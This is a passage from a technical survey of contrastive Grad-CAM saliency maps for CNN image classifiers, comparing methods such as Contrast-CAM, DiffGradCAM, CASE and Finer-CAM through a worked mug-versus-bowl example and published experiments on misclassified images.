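High overlap may be an accurate account of the network rather than a failure of the explanation method, as Williamson and colleagues treat it. ResNet-50 ends with global average pooling and one linear layer, so a Grad-CAM map computed on the feature maps that enter the pooling is an exact breakdown of the logit. If two such maps peak in the same place, both logits get their strongest support there. This is likely for the two highest-scoring classes, because a high score requires a lot of positive evidence, and in a photograph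 of one object most of that evidence will be on the object.

Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Do Explanations Explain?* that a network does not necessarily use different features for different classes in natural images. They therefore built images in which they controlled the evidence. Starting from random noise, they optimised a small patch to raise one class's score while keeping its effect on another class's score close to zero.

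In one experiment, each image had two patches, one for each class, and a good map should move from one patch to the other when the target changes. The measure is 0 if the map moves completely and 1 if it stays the same. Grad-CAM scored 0.176 and Guided Backpropagation 0.555. In the other experiment, each image had a single patch that mattered to only one of the classes. The correlation between how strongly the maps for the two classes highlighted the patch was 0.050 for Grad-CAM and 0.979 for Guided Backpropagation. Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the smallest region that preserves the prediction, did best with two patches (0.039) but scored 0.759 with one.

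When two classes have different evidence in different places, Grad-CAM usually shows the difference. Patches on noise are much simpler than photographs, but the result suggests that the overlap on ResNet-50 is more likely due to shared evidence than to a general inability of Grad-CAM to respond to the target.

Grad-CAM's map also changes when the target is an unlikely class. Rebuffi and colleagues compared the maps for the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring classes on 1,000 ImageNet images. For VGG-16, the correlation was close to 1 with Guided Backpropagation and negative with Grad-CAM. Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, ran a similar test with two networks and two other datasets, and found average correlations of 0.99 for Guided Backpropagation and 0.013 for Grad-CAM. These results don't contradict the CASE diagnostic, because the lowest-scoring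 class tends to have negative weights wherever the winning class has positive ones, which makes its map easy to tell apart. Li and colleagues accept a low correlation only as a necessary condition for a good method, and it is little evidence that the method can distinguish similar classes, such as a mug and a cup.

### Sanity checks that randomise weights or labels

Other tests keep the target class fixed and change the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer starting from the output layer, and redrew the maps at each stage. A map that stays the same throughout can't depend on what the network has learned. In a separate test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Its maps should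 differ from those of a network trained on the real labels.

Grad-CAM passed both tests, while Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. The Mechanical Turk workers saw Guided Grad-CAM pictures in 2016, so a picture can help people name a class even when it barely depends on the network's training. Grad-CAM's result also depends somewhat on the measure. Its maps stayed about as close to the originals as Guided Backpropagation's did when measured by structural similarity, which compares local patterns in two images.

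Adebayo and colleagues warn against judging maps by eye, since some methods still produced plausible outlines of a bird after the researchers randomised several blocks of the network. Their tests don't measure class sensitivity, however, because a method's maps could change with every change in the weights and still be the same for "mug" and "bowl".

### Overlap on misclassified images is still unmeasured

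The CASE diagnostic leaves out misclassified images, the only ones where the predicted-class map and the true-class map have different targets, so its results may not carry over to them. Some errors involve two objects. Rebuffi and colleagues show an image labeled "fence" that the network classifies as a Cardigan Welsh corgi, and the evidence for those two classes probably lies in different places. Other errors involve two names for one object, and the maps may then overlap even more than on correctly classified images. The true label can also rank far below second place, and the CASE diagnostic doesn't cover pairs that include a class ranked that low.

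Recent applied studies describe the maps of misclassified images but don't measure whether the map changes with the target class. *A Compact and Efficient 1.251 Million Parameter Machine Learning CNN Model PD36-C* (2026), on plant diseases, reports that the maps of misclassified leaves are either diffuse or concentrated on symptoms that resemble those of another disease. It shows only one heatmap per leaf, so a reader can't check whether the map for the other disease looks the same. *CNN-Based Retinal OCT Classification* likewise shows only the predicted-class map for each of its four errors.

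### A check for a single image

Anyone with access to the network can measure the overlap on the image in question. This takes three maps from the same layer: one for the predicted class, one for the true label and one for an implausible class as a control. Cai used the least likely class as a control, but since that class is so easy to tell apart, a few unrelated classes chosen at random make a stricter one. The maps should be the raw weighted sums, before rescaling and preferably before ReLU. A simple measure of the difference between maps $M_P$ and $M_T$, summed over all cells, is

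$$D = \frac{\sum_{i,j} |M_P(i,j) - M_T(i,j)|}{\sum_{i,j} \left(|M_P(i,j)| + |M_T(i,j)|\right)}$$

It is 0 for identical maps and 1 for maps that never have the same sign in the same cell. With the original weights, the example network gives these values for "mug" and three other classes:

| Compared with mug | Map | Peak | D | Correlation with the mug map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | (3.8, 3.6, 7.2, 0.2) | 7.2 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
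| Bowl | (7, 4, 0, 3) | 7 | 0.47 | −0.42 |
| Spoon (control) | (2, 2, −4, 0) | 2 | 0.67 | −0.58 |

Rescaling would hide the differences between the peaks, and correlation does not measure them either. D depends on both strength and location, so two maps with the same pattern have a D of one third if one is half as strong as the other. Both correlation and D are therefore worth calculating.

Neither number has an established cut-off, so the control serves as the standard. If the true-class map differs from the predicted-class map about as much as the control does, as with "bowl", the two maps are worth comparing. If the two maps are nearly the same and the control is clearly different, as with "cup", the classes share their evidence, and only the small differences between the raw maps can show what separates the classes. If all three maps are nearly the same, they mostly show where the layer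 is active, and the user should try another layer or another method before interpreting them.

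## Explaining a class alone or against its rivals

A contrastive map shows what separates two classes, even when their single-class maps look almost the same. It explains the difference between the score of one class and the score of another class or group of classes. Most proposed methods amount to subtracting a weighted mixture of other classes' maps from the target class's map. They differ mainly in which classes they include in the mixture and how much weight they give each one.

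### Why a single logit is an incomplete target

A classifier's decision depends only on how its logits compare. If someone adds the same amount $s$ to every logit, every exponential in the softmax formula grows by the same factor, $\exp(s)$, and the factor cancels:

$$\frac{\exp(y^c+s)}{\sum_m \exp(y^m+s)} = \frac{\exp(y^c)}{\sum_m \exp(y^m)}$$

The probabilities and the ranking of the classes stay the same, but the single-class maps can change, as they did in the mug example when the rim weight rose by 10 for every class.

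Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, start from the same observation. For a network with two classes, they show that softmax reduces to a function of the gap between the logits:

$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(y^1-y^2))}$$

A map for $y^1$ alone explains only one of the two numbers that determine this probability.

### Subtracting one map from another

In a network that ends with global average pooling and one linear layer, each class's map averages to its logit, apart from the bias. Subtracting the equation for the true label T from the equation for the predicted class P gives

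$$y^P - y^T = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\big(M_P(i,j) - M_T(i,j)\big) + b^P - b^T$$

The difference map $M_P - M_T$ therefore averages to the logit gap, again apart from the biases. In the mug example, which has no biases, the calculation looks like this:

| Map | a | b | c | d | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Bowl | 7 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Mug minus bowl | −3 | 0 | 8 | −3 | 0.5 |

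The shared rim at b cancels out in the difference map. The supposed handle at c favours "mug" by 8, while a (rim and base) and d (base) each favour "bowl" by 3. Evidence that raises every logit equally does not affect the map, so adding 10 to every rim weight leaves it at (−3, 0, 8, −3).

This map takes only one backward pass. Gradients add and subtract like ordinary numbers, so a developer can run Grad-CAM with $y^P - y^T$ as the score. In a network like VGG-16, where several layers follow the feature maps, the result is an approximation, as the single-class maps are.

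A colour scale with a neutral colour fixed at zero shows which class, if either, each position favours. ReLU would erase the −3 at a and at d, and with it all the evidence that favoured "bowl". Rescaling from the lowest value to the highest would turn (−3, 0, 8, −3) into (0, 0.27, 1, 0), so position b would look like weak support for "mug" although it favours neither class. Swapping P and T only swaps the two colours, so one signed map is enough for both directions of the question.

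### Explaining the probability instead of the logit

Some software already draws a contrastive map without calling it one. InterpretDL, for example, takes the gradient of the softmax probability, which depends on every logit. Cai works out what this does to the map. Write $E_c$ for the Grad-CAM map of the logit for class $c$, before ReLU. Raising the logit of $c$ raises its own probability, and raising the logit of a rival $k$ lowers it:

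$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial y^c} = p_c(1-p_c), \qquad \frac{\partial p_c}{\partial y^k} = -p_c\,p_k \quad (k \neq c)$$

By the chain rule, the gradient of $p_c$ at any cell of a feature map is the sum of the logit gradients there, each multiplied by one of these factors. Averaging over cells and adding up channels preserve such sums, so the map for the probability combines the logit maps in the same way:

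$$E_c^{\text{prob}} = p_c(1-p_c)\,E_c - \sum_{k\neq c} p_c\,p_k\,E_k$$

Since $1-p_c$ is the total probability of the rivals, this simplifies to

$$E_c^{\text{prob}} = p_c\sum_{k\neq c} p_k\,(E_c - E_k)$$

The map is a sum of difference maps, one for each rival, weighted in proportion to that rival's probability. Some intermediate lines in Cai's proof have the signs reversed, but the final formula is right. The derivation doesn't depend on how the network ends, so it holds for VGG-16 too.

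In the mug example, this gives:

| Map for the probability of | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | −0.68 | 0.01 | 1.92 | −0.69 |
| Bowl | 0.71 | 0.01 | −1.82 | 0.70 |
| Spoon | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.10 | −0.01 |

The mug map now has nearly the same pattern as the difference between mug and bowl, because "bowl" is the only serious rival. The spoon map is negative everywhere, so ReLU would leave it blank. The ordinary spoon map highlighted the rim because the rim supports "spoon", but the rim supports the other two classes more.

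Each column adds up to zero because the probabilities always sum to one, so whatever raises one of them must lower the others by the same total. Piland and colleagues mistakenly state this for logits, writing that the gradient of the true logit equals the negative sum of the gradients of all the others, though their method doesn't rely on the claim. The relation holds only for probabilities. The rim weights in the example are 1, 1 and 0.5, which don't sum to zero.

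With only two classes, each sum has a single term:

$$E_1^{\text{prob}} = p_1p_2(E_1-E_2) = -E_2^{\text{prob}}$$

Before ReLU, the two probability maps are exact negatives, so drawing one for the predicted class and another for the true label adds no information. ReLU makes it look as if the network had found evidence for each class in a different place. A small overlap between two such maps results from the formula and doesn't show how well the network distinguishes the classes.

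### Why the probability map fades, and Cai's repair

The same formula also shows when a probability map is likely to fail. Dividing each rival's probability by their total, $1-p_c$, gives weights $\alpha_k$ that sum to one:

$$E_c^{\text{prob}} = p_c(1-p_c)\Big(E_c - \sum_{k\neq c}\alpha_k E_k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{p_k}{1-p_c}$$

The part in large brackets is the pattern, and the factor in front sets its strength. The factor is 0.24 for "mug" and cannot exceed 0.25. It shrinks towards zero as $p_c$ approaches 1, and is about 0.001 at a probability of 0.999. It also shrinks as $p_c$ approaches 0, which matters when the network gave the true label a very low probability.

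In exact arithmetic, rescaling would restore a faint map to full brightness, but computers round. With 32-bit numbers, a probability of $1-10^{-15}$ rounds to exactly 1, so the term for the class's own map becomes zero and only tiny contributions from its rivals' maps remain. If the software adds a small constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero, those contributions stay dark after rescaling. In Cai's example, ResNet-18 identifies an axolotl with a probability above $1-10^{-15}$, and the map for the logit highlights the animal but the map for the probability does not.

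The logit has its own problem in Cai's other example, a photograph of a tiger cat and a boxer. With "tiger cat" as the target, the logit map also highlights the boxer, but the probability map does not. Cai therefore combines the two scores in a target called Residual Softmax Target-Class, or ReST:

$$U_{\text{ReST}} = y^c + \ln p_c$$

The gradient of $\ln p_c$ is the gradient of $p_c$ divided by $p_c$, which removes the leading factor from the probability map. The map for ReST is then

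$$E_c^{\text{ReST}} = E_c + \sum_{k\neq c} p_k\,(E_c - E_k)$$

The sum shrinks when the network is almost certain of $c$, but $E_c$ remains, so the axolotl stays visible in the map. When other classes are serious rivals, the sum contrasts $c$ with them, and the map for Cai's photograph stays on the cat.

The repair also brings back evidence that the classes share. For "mug", ReST gives (2.9, 4.0, 11.1, −1.1), so the rim at b looks like support again even though it didn't help "mug" beat "bowl". A channel that raises every logit equally would also show up. At high confidence, ReST is the same as the ordinary Grad-CAM map. It is a sensible default for getting one usable map of the target class on every image, but it doesn't isolate what decided between two classes.

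The choice among these scores also affects comparisons between methods. *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) lists the explained output among the confounding factors in such comparisons, because two methods may appear to give conflicting explanations when they are explaining different scores.

### What happens when someone differentiates the training loss

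A developer who has labelled images and a training script may be tempted to start the backward pass from the loss, since the code already computes it. For classification, the usual loss is cross-entropy, $-\ln p_T$, where T is the true label. Its gradient with respect to the logits is the list of probabilities minus a "one-hot" list, which has a 1 for the true label and a 0 for every other class:

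$$\frac{\partial(-\ln p_T)}{\partial y^k} = p_k - \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } k=T\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With "bowl" as the true label, the gradient is 0.62 for "mug", −0.63 for "bowl" and 0.01 for "spoon". Weighting the three maps by these numbers and adding them gives (−1.90, −0.02, 4.88, −1.88). After ReLU, only the handle at c remains.

The bright region in this map, the fold of the tablecloth, is evidence against "bowl" relative to its rivals, because the loss rises when the network's confidence in "bowl" falls. The developer might mistake this for the true-class map and conclude nearly the opposite, that the network detected a bowl in the fold. Flipping the sign before ReLU gives the contrastive map in favour of "bowl", which is bright at a and d.

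### Contrast-CAM

In *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*, Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020) deliberately use the gradient of the loss. Their method, Contrast-CAM, shows why the network preferred its prediction, P, to a class Q that the user chooses. The user computes the cross-entropy loss as if Q were the correct label, backpropagates it to the last convolutional layer, and averages the gradients in each channel to get that channel's weight. The contrastive map is the weighted sum of the feature maps.

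The loss gradient derived above makes it possible to write this map in terms of the ordinary ones:

$$\sum_{k\neq Q} p_k\,(E_k - E_Q)$$

If the network is confident in P, nearly all the weight is on the term $E_P - E_Q$, so the Contrast-CAM map is almost the same as the plain difference map. If a third class also has a substantial probability, part of the map explains why that class scored higher than Q. In the mug example, with "bowl" as Q, the third class has little effect, and the result is close to the mug-minus-bowl map multiplied by 0.62, the probability of "mug".

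Prabhushankar and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a spoonbill, a pink wading bird. The ordinary Grad-CAM map highlights the body, which is much like a flamingo's in shape and colour. The Contrast-CAM map for spoonbill against flamingo highlights the neck, and they explain that flamingos have a longer, S-shaped neck. Since the map can only show features that are active in this photograph, the highlighted area is best understood as evidence for the spoonbill from its own neck, not as a picture of the missing S-shape.

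They also took a photograph of a bull mastiff and a cat and computed the contrast with each of the other 999 ImageNet classes. Most of the maps were alike and showed the dog's face. Asking why the class is bull mastiff rather than golf ball or minibus gives much the same answer, because the photograph contains little evidence for either rival to subtract. The map highlighted the snout when the rival was "boxer", a similar breed. AlRegib and Prabhushankar illustrate the same point with the spoonbill, which is highlighted all over when the contrast is a fox. A contrastive map therefore helps most when the rival resembles the target, which is also when two ordinary maps are hardest to tell apart.

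When Q is the predicted class P, the loss gradient is the one that training would use to make the network more confident in P, so the map highlights the regions that lower this confidence. In the bull mastiff photograph, the highlighted region is the cat. In the mug example, the map is (1.10, −0.02, −3.12, 1.12), which highlights the evidence for "bowl" at a and d.

Prabhushankar and colleagues show similar pictures for cars, traffic signs and seismic images. For instance, when the prediction is a convertible and the contrast is a coupé, the map highlights the roof. These examples are plausible, but they did not measure whether changing the highlighted regions would change the decision.

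### Class-contrastive back-propagation and its reproduction

A method that Wang and Wang proposed in 2022, class-contrastive back-propagation, came with such measurements. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated many of the experiments with their own code. The method subtracts a weighted average of the rivals' maps:

$$E_c - \sum_{k\neq c}\alpha_k E_k, \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{\exp(y^k)}{\sum_{m\neq c}\exp(y^m)}$$

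The weights $\alpha_k$ are the same as before, so the formula is the probability map without the factor that makes it fade. The easiest way to get the pattern with Grad-CAM is to differentiate the softmax probability and leave out ReLU. Eriksson and colleagues point out that people had done this long before 2022, and they think the original paper is valuable mainly because it explains what the result means.

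Their first experiment tested whether explaining the logit picks out different pixels from explaining the probability. For nine networks trained on ImageNet, they changed each pixel by up to 0.003, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction that an explanation indicated would help the target class. Following the gradient of the logit mainly raised the logit, whereas following the weighted contrast raised the target's probability and the network's accuracy. Subtracting only the strongest rival had similar effects to the weighted contrast, but subtracting the plain average of all rivals had similar effects to using the logit alone.

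The second experiment used Grad-CAM on a VGG-16 network fine-tuned to recognise bird species. It included only images whose second-ranked class had a probability above 0.1. For each of the top two classes, the researchers kept either the regions with positive values or those with negative values and blurred the rest. They then measured the target class's share of the two classes' combined probability. Keeping positive regions should raise this share, and keeping negative ones should lower it.

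| Regions kept | Target class | Share in the original image | Share using the logit map | Share using the contrastive map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Top-ranked | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.858 |
| Positive | Second-ranked | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 |
| Negative | Top-ranked | 0.712 | 0.428 | 0.271 |
| Negative | Second-ranked | 0.288 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

The contrastive map did better in every row. With the logit map, keeping only the regions that supposedly count against the second-ranked class raised that class's share from 0.288 to 0.402. Blurring may explain part of the rise, since an image with little information should push both shares towards 0.5. The contrastive map still moved the share in the right direction despite the blurring, so it evidently found regions that matter to the choice between the two birds. Many misclassifications involve a similar choice between two classes, with the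 true label a close second.

Eriksson and colleagues rightly warn that such results are to be expected. The test scores each map by its effect on probability, and the contrastive map is computed from that probability's gradient. So the experiment confirms that the map behaves as its formula implies, but doesn't show that people understand it better or that it finds a network's faults.

The advantage also nearly disappears when one class dominates. On images whose second-ranked class had a probability below 0.1, keeping the positive regions gave the top class a share of 0.981 with the logit map and 0.979 with the contrastive map. With no clear runner-up, the weights $\alpha_k$ spread over many classes whose maps partly cancel, so little is left to subtract. Eriksson and colleagues note that directly comparing the correct class with the wrongly predicted one would still be useful on such images.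 When the model is confidently wrong, for example, the weighted average may hardly include the true label, while the difference map for P and T always gives it full weight.

They couldn't reproduce the look of the original heatmaps. Their own had much larger negative areas, perhaps because the 2022 paper doesn't describe how its heatmaps were made. They also tried the method on vision transformers, networks that split an image into patches and let every patch influence every other. Grad-CAM's heatmaps for these networks were mostly nonsense, with or without the contrast. A method based on the transformer's attention weights worked better and separated the rice from the noodles in a picture of a meal.

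### DiffGradCAM and the choice of baseline

DiffGradCAM makes the choice of rivals explicit. It replaces the logit $y^c$ with $y^c - \beta$, where the baseline $\beta$ summarises the logits of all the other classes. Piland and colleagues compare three baselines:

- The mean baseline is the plain average of the other logits, so every rival counts equally.
- The max baseline is the highest of the other logits, so only the strongest rival counts.
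- The log-sum-exp baseline is the logarithm of the average of the rivals' exponentials, $\log\big(\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{k\neq c}\exp(y^k)\big)$, where $C$ is the number of classes. It is a smooth version of the maximum.

The gradient of the log-sum-exp baseline with respect to a rival's logit is the weight $\alpha_k$. Before ReLU, this version of DiffGradCAM therefore produces the same map as class-contrastive back-propagation, although the two methods are derived from different arguments. The max baseline gives the difference map for the target and its strongest rival. If the image is misclassified and the target is the true label, that rival is the predicted class, so the map shows what favours T over P.

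Piland and colleagues drew all three versions for 5,000 ImageNet images and four networks and compared them with ordinary Grad-CAM. They rescaled the maps to between 0 and 1 and averaged the squared difference over the pixels.

| Baseline | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Max | 0.085 | 0.086 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
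| Log-sum-exp | 0.062 | 0.066 | 0.085 | 0.006 |

They count the mean baseline's close match to Grad-CAM as a success, because it makes the method a "drop-in replacement" for Grad-CAM. But a map that is practically identical to Grad-CAM's also fails to show which evidence the classes share, so someone who wants to know why one class beat another has a reason to avoid this baseline.

The match probably follows from how networks learn. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is the probabilities minus the one-hot label, which sums to zero over the classes. For each channel in the last layer, a training step therefore raises some classes' weights by exactly as much as it lowers the others'. This keeps the sum of the weights over the classes at its initial value, usually close to zero, and the common practice of weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly during training, brings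 it closer still. If the maps of all $C$ classes sum to zero, subtracting the average of the rivals' maps only multiplies the target's map by $C/(C-1)$, and rescaling removes that factor.

The weights in the mug example don't sum to zero, so the mean baseline does change the map, to (−0.5, 1, 10, −1.5). But it gives "spoon", which has a probability of 1%, as much influence as "bowl". The rim at b then appears to support "mug" because it favors "mug" over "spoon".

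Piland and colleagues recommend the mean baseline for networks with many classes because it varies less with the other logits and better resists training that makes single-class maps misleading without changing the network's decisions. Those are good reasons if the aim is a stable map, but the max or log-sum-exp baseline is better for explaining an error. All three took about 50 milliseconds per map, the same as Grad-CAM.

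### CASE and Finer-CAM

CASE, the method that Williamson and colleagues tested with their own diagnostic, selects its rivals from the network's past mistakes. It starts from a confusion matrix, a table of how often the network gives each class's images each possible label, and takes the three classes most often confused with the target. It then computes the gradient $g$ of the target's logit and the average gradient $r$ of the three rivals' logits. The last step removes from $g$ the part that points in the same direction as $r$, which leaves

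$$g - t\,r, \qquad t = \frac{g\cdot r}{r\cdot r}$$

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products, so $r\cdot r$ is the sum of the squared entries of $r$. The remainder is at right angles to the rivals' average gradient. A small change to the feature maps in that direction would raise the target's logit without changing the rivals' average logit. CASE weights the feature maps by the remainder and then applies ReLU.

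This is also a subtraction, but the formula sets the amount. With "bowl" as the only rival in the mug example, the weights are (1, 2, 0) for "mug" and (1, 0, 1.5) for "bowl". The fraction in the formula is 1/3.25, or about 0.31, and subtracting 0.31 times the bowl map from the mug map gives (1.8, 2.8, 8, −0.9). The shared rim at b loses only about a third of its value, so CASE doesn't remove everything that two classes share, although Williamson and colleagues describe it as isolating features unique to the target. The map also isn't a breakdown of the decision, because its average, 2.9, is neither a logit nor a logit gap.

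When two gradients point in almost the same direction, very little remains after the subtraction. Williamson and colleagues checked 4,774 maps for this and found none where the remainder was less than a millionth of the original gradient. But much larger remainders can still produce misleading maps. "Mug" and the very similar class "cup" from the previous section have a remainder of about 5%. The resulting map peaks at 0.02, compared with 8 for the ordinary mug map, and rescaling then makes this faint evidence look as bright as any other. A contrastive map of two close classes should always include its raw peak value or the logit gap.

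Finer-CAM, which Zhang and colleagues developed for classes that differ only in details, compares the target with a few similar classes. It takes the gradient of $y^c - \lambda y^k$, where the user sets $\lambda$ to control the strength of the comparison. The result is ordinary Grad-CAM when $\lambda$ is 0 and the difference map when $\lambda$ is 1. For the blue grosbeak and the grandala, the subtraction reduces the weight of the blue body that both species share and leaves the wings more prominent. An intermediate value keeps some of the shared evidence visible, which can help a reader see where the object is, but the map no longer adds up to the logit gap.

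All of these methods can be compared on the mug example:

| Method | What it subtracts from the mug map | Map before ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Nothing | (4, 4, 8, 0) |
| Difference map, max baseline, Finer-CAM at full strength | The bowl map | (−3, 0, 8, −3) |
| Class-contrastive back-propagation, log-sum-exp baseline | Average of the rivals, weighted by probability | (−2.9, 0.1, 8.1, −2.9) |
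| Mean baseline | Plain average of the rivals | (−0.5, 1, 10, −1.5) |
| CASE, with "bowl" as the only rival | 0.31 times the bowl map | (1.8, 2.8, 8, −0.9) |

The handle is the brightest spot in every row. The methods differ on the rim at b and on whether location a supports "mug" or "bowl". The mug map alone wasn't enough to resolve either question.

### Training with the difference

If the difference between two maps reflects the decision better than either map alone, it might also guide training better. Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *Divisive Decisions*, tested this on two-class tasks. An existing technique rewards a network when its true-class map resembles a map of the regions people consider important. Their variant, Difference Salience, subtracts the wrong-class map from the true-class map before rescaling, then compares the result with the human map.

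They trained ten DenseNet-121 networks for each method and task and measured the AUROC, the probability that a network scores a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Task | AUROC with the true-class map | AUROC with Difference Salience |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal chest X-rays | 0.866 ± 0.005 | 0.857 ± 0.005 |
| Fake irises | 0.786 ± 0.091 | 0.770 ± 0.097 |
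| Synthetic faces | 0.602 ± 0.029 | 0.651 ± 0.041 |

Training with the difference map helped with faces and slightly hurt with X-rays. For irises, the change was much smaller than the spread between training runs. These mixed results don't count against the difference map as an explanation, because the experiment tested it as a training target. A map can describe a decision correctly and still be a poor training target, for instance if the regions that people marked matter to both classes.

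### What a contrastive map costs

The main drawback is that someone has to choose the rival, and the choice changes the answer. The rim at b is irrelevant to "mug" when the rival is "bowl", but it supports "mug" when the rival is "spoon", which gives a difference map of (2, 2, 12, 0). Both maps are correct. For a misclassified image with a reliable label, P and T are the obvious pair. Without a label, the second-ranked class or the probability-weighted average is a reasonable substitute, but either may leave out the image's true class. The three classes that CASE takes from the confusion matrix may also leave it out, and Williamson and colleagues add that the matrix itself may be unreliable when data are scarce or some classes are rare.

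Contrastive maps don't always find the regions with the largest effect on the prediction, either. Williamson and colleagues blanked out the brightest 5% of pixels in each map and measured how far the predicted class's probability fell. The drop for CASE did not differ significantly from Grad-CAM's on any of the four networks. On VGG-19, LayerCAM and Score-CAM produced significantly larger average drops (0.154 and 0.147) than CASE (0.132). Williamson and colleagues write that Grad-CAM++ did too, but the drop they report for it is significantly smaller, at 0.102.

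They explain the losses by noting that the features unique to a class needn't be the ones whose removal lowers its probability most. This seems right, because blanking out a bird's whole head may lower the score of every bird species, so that an unrelated class gains probability. Blanking out the one marking that separates two species affects only the choice between them. A large drop in probability is therefore a poor test of a map meant to explain a choice between two particular classes. The change in the logit gap between those classes would be a fairer test.

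Finally, subtraction removes the support that the two classes share. The difference map is zero at b, where the rim strongly supports both classes, and it would also be zero on a patch of empty tablecloth. A developer who saw only the difference map couldn't tell whether the network had responded to the rim. The two single-class maps show this, so the difference map is most useful next to them, with all three on the same scale.

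## Reading both maps when a classification is wrong or two classifiers disagree

On a misclassified image, the difference between the two maps can suggest a cause for the error but can't confirm it, because the maps only show where the supporting features are. Checking the cause requires changing the image or the training data and running the network again. The table lists five patterns, where P is the predicted class, T is the true label, and "lead" is the logit of P minus the logit of T.

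| Pattern | What it suggests | What should happen if that is right |
|---|---|---|
| The maps cover different objects | The network registers both objects but ranks them differently from the dataset | Masking the object in the P map puts T first |
| The maps cover different parts of one object | One part resembles P | Masking that part shrinks or reverses the lead |
| Both maps cover the same region | The two classes share most of their evidence | Masking the region lowers both logits but barely changes the lead |
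| The P map covers the background | The network relies on surroundings that often accompany P | Masking the background shrinks or reverses the lead |
| The T map is weak or scattered | The network registers little evidence for T | No single mask lowers the logit of T by much |

### Masking as a test

Selvaraju and colleagues moved a square mask across the image, covering one patch at a time, and recorded how much the score of one class changed at each position. If the score drops, the covered patch supported the class, and if it rises, they suggest the patch may belong to a competing class. They tried masks from 10 to 90 pixels wide and found that 35 pixels gave a good balance between sharp and smooth results.

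A bright region in a Grad-CAM map is a sensible place to start masking, but it may not matter to the class score. On 2,510 labelled photographs of everyday scenes from PASCAL VOC 2007, the rank correlation between Grad-CAM maps and masking results was 0.254, where 1 would mean that both methods put the patches in the same order. This agreement is weak, though Selvaraju and colleagues count it as a success because Guided Backpropagation reached only 0.168.

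In the mug example, masking the supposed handle at c puts "bowl" ahead, while masking the rim at b doesn't change the lead "mug" has over "bowl". A developer who recorded only the mug logit would see it fall in both cases, and might wrongly count the rim as part of why the model chose "mug" over "bowl".

The fill used for the masked area also matters. In the paper *POLY-CAM*, Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer (2022) prefer a blurred copy of the image to a plain colour, because a plain patch creates sharp edges that might disturb the prediction. They warn that even blurred images differ from natural ones, so a developer should also mask a region of the same size elsewhere to see how much the masking itself changes the scores.

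The opposite test keeps the region and blurs everything else. Englebert and colleagues built one version of their method on hiding regions and another on revealing them. The version based on hiding highlighted an object's surroundings more often. Hiding the surroundings can evidently affect the classification even when they aren't enough to produce the class on their own, so it's worth running both tests.

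### Different objects: the sandbar and the volcano

The best-known pairs of maps for misclassified images date from 2016 and were made with VGG-16, a network from 2014. They illustrate how to read the maps, but they don't show how current classifiers fail. Selvaraju and colleagues examined a picture of a volcano that VGG-16 classified as "sandbar". The map for "sandbar" highlighted the foreground, and the map for "volcano" highlighted the volcano. They attribute the error partly to ambiguous classes, since the picture fits both names.

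That seems likely, and the mistake then reflects the labelling more than the network's ability to recognise volcanoes. (The next section covers wrong or incomplete labels.) But Selvaraju and colleagues also write that the network "knows" where the volcano is, which goes too far. The map shows only that features there raised the volcano score. Masking the foreground could check whether they raised it enough. If "volcano" then came first, the reading would hold. If some third class came first, the evidence for the volcano was weaker than the map suggested.

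The rank of the true label gives a first indication without any masking. On ImageNet, VGG-16 had a top-1 error of 30.38% and a top-5 error (the share of images whose true label was not among the five highest-scoring classes) of 10.89%. The true label was therefore in second to fifth place in nearly two thirds of its errors. In the rest it ranked lower, although its map may look just as convincing.

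In another of the 2016 examples, VGG-16 classified an image as "syringes". Selvaraju and colleagues say that people would struggle to explain this prediction without its map, and conclude that predictions that seem unreasonable can have reasonable explanations. That may be true, but a person who has already read the word "syringes" will look for something thin and pointed in the bright region. Masking that region would show whether the prediction depended on it.

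### Different parts of one object: the shark, the doctor and the nurse

One possible example is a tiger shark that ResNet-18 classified as a hammerhead. Cai compares its hammerhead map, which highlights the tail, with the maps of a tiger shark and a hammerhead that the network classified correctly. Both of those maps cover the whole body, which suggests that the tail was important to the error. But the photographs differ, so the contrast may also come from the pose or how much of each animal is visible.

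Cai doesn't show a tiger-shark map for the misclassified image. If that map peaked on the body, the pair would fit this pattern, and masking the tail should shrink the lead of "hammerhead" over "tiger shark". If it also peaked on the tail, the explanation that the model confused the two sharks because their tails look alike would lose most of its support.

In another case from 2016, Selvaraju and colleagues acted on what the maps suggested. They trained a VGG-16 network to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 pictures for each from an image search engine. The network did well on other search results but reached only 82% accuracy on the test images. It classified several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors, and the maps for its predictions highlighted faces and hairstyles.

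A possible reason was the imbalance in the training pictures, where 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers added male nurses and female doctors, kept the number of pictures per class the same, and retrained the network. The new model reached 90% accuracy. It correctly classified two doctors whom the original model had mistaken for nurses, and its maps for them highlighted the white coat and the stethoscope.

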